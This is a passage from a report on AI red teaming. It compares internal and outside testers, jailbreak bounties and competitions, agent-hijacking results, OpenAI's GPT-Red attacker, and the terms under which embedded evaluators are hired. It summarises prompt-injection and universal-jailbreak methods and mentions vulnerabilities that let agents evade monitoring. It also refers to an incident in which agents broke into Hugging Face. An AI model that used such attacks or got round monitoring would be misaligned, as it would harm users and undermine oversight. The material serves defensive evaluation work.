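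OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, gives more figures for the biological safeguards. OpenAI gave a pre-release version to 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, rating 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing. Sixteen exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either patched each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which defeated some layers of defence but not all. UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. These seven were counted separately from the dozen or more reports, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice.

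Ranking the three groups by these results would be a mistake because the groups worked for different lengths of time on different versions of the system. UK AISI also had non-public information about the safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges made flaws easier to find than they would be for a malicious user.

The card contains one comparison that bears on expertise. When OpenAI tested the model's own training without the other safeguards, the model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of challenging prompts from the biosafety specialists, compared with 3.1% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling those of ordinary users. However, OpenAI selected both sets and drew the specialists' prompts from a campaign meant to break the safeguards, so the specialists' training in biology may explain only part of the gap.

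Anthropic worked with the same two government bodies and published its account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as OpenAI. The two bodies tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, both before and after deployment, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching the individual attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic says that bug bounties produce many varied reports, while small expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge. If that is right, a bounty would be a poor substitute for a team like CAISI's.

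UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm that this work took place. Neither government account includes figures, so the numbers come from a company with an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

None of these accounts offers a controlled comparison, and neither company lists what its own staff found in the same safeguards. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns but doesn't separate the staff's results from the outsiders'. UK AISI attacked prototypes that OpenAI was still improving, so OpenAI's staff might have found some of the same flaws before launch. The two vulnerabilities that CAISI found are probably better evidence that the internal team missed something, because CAISI attacked a product that OpenAI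 had already tested and released.

### New attacks and more attackers

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes how CAISI staff and UK AISI tried to hijack agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in October 2024. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and comes across hidden instructions to do something harmful. The team developed new attacks on a random selection of office tasks, then measured them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in AgentDojo. These figures compare new attacks with existing ones, not outside testers with internal teams. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated travel, banking and messaging settings.

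Both figures come from the same outside testers, so the test compares attacks written for a particular model with older, standard ones. Anthropic's own staff could in principle have written the new attacks. The test does show that an internal team that only runs a standard set could report an 11% success rate for a system that a determined attacker would hijack most of the time. Before paying for outsiders, an owner should ask whether the staff write new attacks for each version of the system. If they don't, an outside team that does could add a great deal, although the owner might get much of the same benefit by having the staff write new attacks themselves.

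CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their success rate. Across five harmful tasks, the average rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked easily. Repeating an attack is useful, but testers eventually learn very little from further attempts.

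In a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, an average of roughly 600 each, to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The size of the crowd may not explain this result, since a dozen persistent experts might also have broken all 13. To show that it mattered, we would need to know how many new kinds of attack each additional group of participants contributed. Overlap between testers' findings can also help to estimate how many flaws remain, as a later section explains.

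In the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks on weaker models didn't transfer to stronger ones in the same way. A firm that has broken several well-defended systems may therefore know attacks that a buyer's internal team has never seen, because that team works mostly on its own product.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

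Evidence is mixed on whether outsiders report bad news more freely. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed AI systems or worked closely with those who did. They included employees of technology companies, staff of outside contractors, and university researchers.

Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed launch date. An engineer who tested her own company's virtual fitting app mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. In one project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side.

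But the clearest accounts of pressure came from the two outsourced testers. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other said that after he helped break into an AI weather forecasting system and pause the sensors connected to it, leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Hiring outside testers evidently didn't remove the incentive to produce a clean result in these cases. The section on choosing an outside team discusses these conflicts of interest.

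Ren and colleagues also report a university researcher's view that internal red teamers become less creative because they know how their colleagues trained the model and so tend to look for flaws along the same lines. This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion. However, UK AISI used its knowledge of how OpenAI's safeguards worked to design attacks, and OpenAI regarded this as a strength. Testers can apparently know a system without accepting its designers' assumptions. An owner who keeps outsiders ignorant to preserve their fresh perspective may just make them slower.

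The study is small, the researchers recruited some participants through other participants, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. It shows that this kind of pressure happens and that outside testers can face it too, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often.

### What an internal team does better

An internal team starts early enough to object to a design while it is still easy to change. It already knows which parts of the system the engineers worry about, and it will still be there for the next version. Outsiders need time to catch up. Anthropic found that ongoing work with the government testers uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations could, which suggests that some of the best outside testing depends on the testers becoming a little more like an internal team.

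Outsiders can also lose their early access. Anthropic didn't give UK testers a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still find problems afterwards, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone used the model. An owner who relies on outsiders for a certain kind of test needs another way to run it when they aren't available.

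Automation is the largest recent change in favour of internal teams. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the automated attackers that OpenAI was using by December 2025 to search for flaws in its Atlas browser's agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, mostly through prompt injection. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when it caused a failure and the defenders when they resisted and still completed their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

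OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the GPT-Red model with human red teamers. In a recreation of an earlier red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had seen in training. Human red teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

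This is OpenAI's test of its own tool, and the size of the gap depends on who the human testers were and how much time and how many attempts they had. The test also compares a machine with people, not insiders with outsiders. Still, if the result is even roughly right, it weakens the case for hiring outsiders simply to have more attackers, because a company with a tool like this can make more attempts in an afternoon than a contracted team could in months.

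Few owners of high-value AI systems have their own model for automating attacks. OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as some of its largest comparable training runs, and does not share it. For a smaller company, hiring an outside firm may be the only practical way to test its system against strong automated attacks.

People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. It is poor at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation and not yet very good at using images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*. Testing a model against the same attacker that helped train it can also be misleading. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which is impressive but weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker who works differently. The result also depends on which of GPT-Red's attacks are used. When OpenAI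 tried some of the strongest ones, fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% against GPT-5, MIT Technology Review reports.

GPT-Red also provides an example of rediscovery in AI. OpenAI's researchers thought it had found a new type of attack, in which a model mistakes false notes for its own earlier reasoning. After MIT Technology Review published its article, outside researchers said they had found a very similar attack at about the same time. Their attack had been part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack before the other team first wrote about theirs, but it has since acknowledged their work in its paper.

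One such coincidence shows that an automated internal attacker and an outside team can find the same flaw, but not how often they do. An owner with a strong automated attacker should therefore ask outsiders to do the work that the attacker does badly, such as long conversations or attacks like CAISI's that combine an ordinary software flaw with agent hijacking. OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and has it look for all the variations, so a single new idea from an outside tester can now help block many attacks that the tester never tried.

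## Choosing an outside team and keeping it independent

Before hiring an outside team, a company needs to establish that the team can find the flaws its own staff can't test for, and that it will be free to report them even if the company dislikes the results. Skill is easier to judge than independence because testers have track records. Independence depends on who controls the money, access to the system and the final draft of the report, so a client can weaken it without asking a tester to lie.

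### Who is available

| Kind of team | What it suits | What it costs | Secrecy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist contractor | A product with a launch date | A negotiated fee, seldom public | High | Wants the next contract |
| Individual domain experts | Judging whether an answer is dangerous | Fees for their time | High | May not know how to get past a filter |
| Government institute | Threats to national security | Mostly the owner's staff time | High | Serves few companies and sets its own priorities |
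| Embedded evaluator | Questions that need internal code, data or staff | Weeks or months of supervised access | High | Depends on the host for almost everything |
| Invited bug bounty | Varied attacks on one safeguard | Prizes for valid reports | Moderate | Nobody has to take part |
| Open competition | Breadth, and finding new talent | Prizes and a platform | Low | People chase whatever scores points |

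A contractor can start on an agreed date and keep the findings private while the client repairs the flaws. But some contractors also sell defenses. Gray Swan, which two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, has 20 large corporate customers and earns most of its revenue from the leading AI laboratories, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan sells an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal, which blocks harmful requests and answers. Buyers usually worry that a contractor will report too little, but a firm that sells both a test and a remedy also has a reason to dwell on the flaws its remedy fixes.

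Individual experts are most useful when a model's answers are hard to judge. Someone without laboratory training can't tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. However, a biologist may not know how to get past a filter, so the client may need to add someone who does. Individuals also have little power if the client disputes their judgement. Most of the ChatGPT Agent answers that biosafety specialists rated unsafe fell below risk thresholds that OpenAI had set itself, though OpenAI may well have been right about those answers.

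CAISI and UK AISI are government institutes that work with leading developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI values their expertise in national security, but developers can withhold early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody can simply hire these institutes, so a hospital with a valuable diagnostic assistant would probably have to find another outside team.

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who temporarily works inside the developer's premises or systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch a model during training and question staff directly. Embedded evaluators suit problems that nobody can study through the public product, such as whether the developer's monitoring would notice an agent that misbehaves. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture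 each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That budget is meant to build a new industry, not to pay for one engagement, but few buyers will be able to afford anything similar.

### What crowds find, and at what price

Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers through both an invited bounty and a public challenge. These classifiers are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and they are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited bounty, and Anthropic published the results of the public challenge in February 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a larger competition that Gray Swan ran that spring, in which participants tried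 to make AI agents break their rules.

| Programme | People | Effort | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's agent competition | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | About $170,000 in prizes | Over 60,000 successes, against all 22 models |

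The public challenge cost Anthropic about $15 in prizes for each hour of attack, far less than a security firm would charge, because nearly everyone worked for nothing. Forbes describes a 23-year-old security engineer who has entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and won $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch the models fail. A buyer can't rely on that motive to attract testers to a product that is dull or takes a week to learn.

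In Anthropic's two tests, the public found a universal jailbreak and the invited group didn't, but this may not mean that public testing works better, because the two groups attacked different systems. The invited group faced a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic had made the later version more usable. The prototype's stricter filters may have stopped the invited group, and might have stopped the public too. The public result also depended on very few of the 339 participants. If one of them hadn't taken part, Anthropic might have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

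Gray Swan's 60,000 successful attacks were about 3% of attempts, and they don't represent 60,000 separate flaws, because someone who finds an attack that works has good reason to reuse it on the next model or task. An owner who sponsors a competition should ask how many different attacks the participants found and reward new ones, so that the prize money doesn't go to thousands of copies of the same attack.

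Competitions can also help an owner find people to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise open to any resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three models, trying for example to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organisers then picked a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers and had it attack office software from four companies in person. Kennedy and several co-authors helped to run such exercises, so they aren't neutral judges of their value. Even so, the method lets an owner without contacts in the field see people work before trusting them with anything sensitive.

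Secrecy is harder to keep with a crowd of testers than with a contractor. About 15,000 people use Gray Swan's platform, and Forbes reports that its users attack some models before release. An owner can keep a bounty small, as Anthropic did, but a few hundred strangers will still learn something about how the safeguards behave. A contractor is usually the better choice for a system connected to real customer accounts.

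### Who pays, who grants access, who edits and who publishes

None of these arrangements guarantees independence. Ren and colleagues' study included contractors who presumably had the skill to beat the defenders but whose boss wanted the defenders to win. Before relying on any outside test, a reader should ask who paid for it, who decides whether the testers get access again, who could edit the report and who could publish it. The answers often differ, and a tester who takes no fee may still need the company's goodwill to do the next test.

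METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI's employees accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities that could have helped agents avoid monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

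OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. They also couldn't independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some previous evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, they said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

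That limit is reasonable for a red team, since a full account of how to escape monitoring would help anyone who wanted to do it. But OpenAI controlled the access, could cut the public text, and shared control over what was published. The pilot was a good way for OpenAI to learn about its flaws. It gave outsiders much weaker grounds for confidence, because they had to trust OpenAI's word about the fixes and couldn't tell how much was missing from the summary.

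The same two organisations also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that it took no payment from OpenAI for this assessment. OpenAI did cover the investigators' use of AI models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 at list prices. It planned to give them two days on site, but extended this to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

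Critics objected that OpenAI had too much influence over METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for the report to be called independent. OpenAI could redact the text and could decline to invite the investigators back. The report partly answers this at the start, stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* adds that METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

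That admission is the best evidence for the critics' case, since it shows that a company can influence a report without deleting anything from it. It doesn't make the published findings false. The report was embarrassing to OpenAI, and a damaging finding that survives the client's review is probably sound, though readers can infer much less from the absence of damaging findings.

OpenAI told Reuters that it isn't seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The summer pilot's terms were stricter.

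Outside testers who can choose their own methods may still need the client's approval to publish. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged open-ended testing in which outside laboratories applied their own methods. But METR worked on GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and said the approval requirement applied to none of the other reports on its website. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also states whether the companies removed anything else important to its conclusions. Such a statement places very little burden on the client and is very informative for readers, so a client who refuses to allow one should have a good reason.

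Anthropic gave METR more freedom over its conclusions in a study of how fast the company's research is accelerating, which METR published in November 2026, but Anthropic also redacted the study heavily. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but Anthropic made that decision itself, and readers can't see the withheld material to judge whether they agree.

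Personal ties, like fees, can affect an outside team's independence. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2024. He chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major model launches, according to Forbes. OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer less than a month after the firm started. Kolter therefore has an interest in a company that tests OpenAI's models and a role in judging whether those models are safe to launch. There is no evidence that this has made any test less rigorous, and his knowledge of attacks is a good reason to have him on the committee. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having other directors decide on launches for which Gray Swan's results matter.

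### From employee-level access to negotiated access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by 22 September OpenAI had set out seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix the flaws they find before publication. Such a delay protects users, provided it has an end date.

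But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might pass secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them work and barring them from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms.

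More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Retaliation soon became a concern for employees too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less, and talking with staff is one of the main reasons to embed an evaluator.

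OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table below draws on that announcement, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Its task at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
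|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
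| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |

Only part of this programme is red teaming. Apollo and METR come closest when they examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a misbehaving model. Transluce is reviewing the quality of tests, and Goodfire's work sounds more like research for a client. A company that copies the programme to have its product attacked may get a careful review instead.

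Critics focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company decide so much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

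On the published terms, Mowshowitz seems right. Employees aren't usually limited to speaking only with approved colleagues, and only about an agreed topic. But the assessors still get source code, training data and unreleased models that bounty hunters don't see. The arrangement could produce excellent findings for OpenAI while leaving the public unsure what else there was to find.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Accenture is also investing alongside Anthropic. Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* points out that Faculty depends on Anthropic in two ways, because Anthropic pays it and works with its owner. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

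### An experiment with who pays

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether such dependence changes what an inspector reports. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

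For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The other plants kept hiring auditors as before.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For particulates, they reported violations in 7% of cases, while the back-checks found them in 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that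 the improvement came from the rules rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

The experiment is better evidence about independence than any comparison of AI testers, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and measured the true values separately. But they changed several things at once, so the results can't show how much central payment would achieve without back-checks or the random assignment of auditors. A company that only routes an evaluator's fee through a foundation therefore has no basis for expecting an 80% improvement.

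Red teaming is also harder to check than a pollution audit. A second inspector can measure a chimney's pollution, but nobody knows how many flaws an AI system has. If one red team finds nothing and a second finds a flaw, the second may have been more honest, more skilled or just luckier. Planting known flaws would test how diligently a team searches, but it would be a poor test of the team's imagination.

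Random assignment requires a pool of testers who can replace each other. Gujarat had enough auditors to take readings at hundreds of plants. But very few teams can judge whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a web-security firm chosen by lottery for that job would be independent but unqualified. A lottery is more realistic for ordinary products such as customer-service agents, because more teams can test them.

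The motives also differ. Most of the plants in Gujarat probably wanted a certificate rather than information, whereas an owner who commissions a red team in order to fix flaws gains nothing by choosing a lenient tester. The experiment therefore applies best to tests whose results go to someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or the public, who have reason to want to choose the tester themselves. A company can provide some of this independence by letting its board or a large customer choose the team, fixing the fee before anyone sees the results, and paying a different firm to repeat a sample of the tests.

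### When the law decides

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers against live systems, which is red teaming in the narrow sense. A test could include an AI assistant that supports one of a bank's critical functions.

DORA does allow many of these firms to use internal testers. To do so, a firm needs its regulator's approval, enough dedicated staff and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and it must get its information about likely attackers from an outside provider. It must also hire outside testers for every third test. The most significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outside testers. Buyers in other industries could sensibly follow a similar model, with a capable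 internal team doing the frequent testing and outside testers coming in at fixed intervals, whether or not the staff think they need help.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify who must do it. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, in addition to testing by their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a shortage of testers can then excuse a developer from outside scrutiny. The code also lists outside security reviews among its measures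 for protecting models, and gives developers some room to judge when these are necessary.

California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving even internal auditors. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, it won't bring in many outside testers if companies commit to so little.

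A duty to audit is also different from a duty to red team. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its legal obligations, which they may do without attacking anything. The voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation, but Reuters reports that it left open how evaluators should do it. An owner subject to an audit rule may need a firm that is good at examining records and interviewing managers, and a separate team to attack the product.

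## Setting the scope, the access and the terms

Once an owner has chosen an outside team, the two must agree on what the team may attack, which version of the system it gets, how much it can see, how long it has and what it must do if something goes wrong. These decisions limit what the test can find. Even a skilled, independent team will miss flaws in parts of the system it was not allowed to test.

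### The threat model and the boundary

The threat model comes first because the other choices depend on it. For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For Comet, one answer would be the theft of a user's private email by anyone who can get the assistant to read a web page. To test for this, the testers will need to set up web pages as well as talk to the assistant.

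At OpenAI, staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know which abilities they expect to improve. Outside experts then narrow the list or add to it. For GPT-4, the company prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. An owner that gives testers a fixed threat model loses some of the outside perspective it is paying for.

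A useful threat model also includes the attacker's resources. A teenager with one account and a free afternoon may want the same thing as a fraud gang with 1,000 stolen accounts and six months, but banning accounts will stop only the teenager.

Next, the owner lists the parts of the system and marks which ones the testers may attack. The model is only one of them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that the same model can underpin many systems with different risks. A team with only a chat window can look for jailbreaks, but it can't properly examine a connector (the software that links an agent to another service, such as a billing system), the store where the agent keeps its passwords and keys, or the servers that hold the weights. If such a team finds nothing, the owner still doesn't know whether those parts are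 safe.

If an owner hires one firm to attack the software and another to attack the model, and bars each from testing the other's part, both could miss a combined attack like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent. The scope should therefore cover the attacker's whole route, even if several departments own parts of it.

Other companies will own some parts of the AI system, and the system's owner can't authorise an attack on those parts. A business that rents its model from a developer and its servers from a cloud provider has to get their permission or leave those parts out of the test. It should record each exclusion so that readers of the final report know what the red team didn't test.

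### Which version to test

OpenAI gives testers different versions of a model at different times. Ahmad and colleagues describe four stages.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do with nothing holding it back, early enough to influence later training | How well the safeguards will work. An unfinished model is also harder to use, so testers may underrate its abilities |
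| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should, and what later training has added to its abilities | How safe the finished product will be |
| Before release, safeguards in the model and around it | Whether refusals and at least some of the filters work together | How well the owner detects and responds to misuse, if those systems aren't running yet |
| The live product | How everything works together, including outside tools, monitoring and account bans | What was wrong before users had access |

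If a model without safeguards gives testers instructions for growing a pathogen, that may affect whether the developer should release it at all, but it doesn't show that a customer could get the same answer. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that testing an early model can reveal new risks without testing for gaps in the planned safeguards. Testing the live product gives the most realistic results, but attackers may already have found the same flaws by then.

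Owners can combine stages, as OpenAI did by letting CAISI study the design of ChatGPT Agent before release and attack it afterwards. A company that can afford only one round should usually choose the third stage, because the testers face most of the safeguards and the company can still fix flaws before launch. It could reserve a day or two of testing to check whether its monitoring detects an attack on the live product.

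The owner also needs to record which version the team tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the test no longer applies to it. The owner can freeze the version or at least tell the testers about each change.

### How much the testers may see

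UK AISI had unusually deep access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let it attack safeguard prototypes that were not yet public, so its findings could reach the engineers while they were still building them. OpenAI also supplied "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed. Testers can use these to learn whether a model is unable to answer a dangerous question or is only refusing to, and whether the filters catch a harmful answer when the model gives one.

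UK AISI also read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, which helped it judge what counted as a violation. It could see the reasoning of the safety monitor, a model that checks conversations for misuse, and so work out why the monitor had or hadn't flagged an attempt. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and account bans, so the testers could probe one layer at a time and keep working after an attempt that would normally have got them banned. UK AISI confirms that it had non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

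This access let UK AISI find some flaws much more easily than a real attacker could. Even so, OpenAI reports that by the end the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack that beat the full set of safeguards, and that they triggered many moderation flags along the way. Those flags would probably have led to a ban if enforcement had been on.

Suppose testers set off 400 flags while developing an attack, and the owner normally bans an account after five. A criminal who took the same path would need 80 accounts. That would stop most amateurs, but perhaps not a gang that buys accounts in bulk, and someone who had practised on a similar model elsewhere might need far fewer. The owner should still fix the flaw, though it may be less urgent than one that works on the first try from an ordinary account. To judge the urgency, the owner needs the testers to record what privileged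 access they used for each finding and how many flags they set off. The testers should also try to repeat the worst attacks from an ordinary account.

The case for deep access is that attackers can spend months on a system and may learn about it from leaks or former employees, while a contracted team has only a few weeks. Inside information makes up for some of the missing time. But if the owner mainly wants to know how hard the product is for a stranger to break, giving the testers inside information will skew the result.

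Evaluators usually describe the level of access by the colour of a box. With black-box access, testers can send requests and see the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers full access to the internals. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, training data and logs.

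These labels are too vague for a contract. Charnock and colleagues class a helpful-only model as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues do not. They also disagree about fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the testers' own data. A buyer and a tester could agree to "black-box access" and expect different things, so the contract should list each form of access by name.

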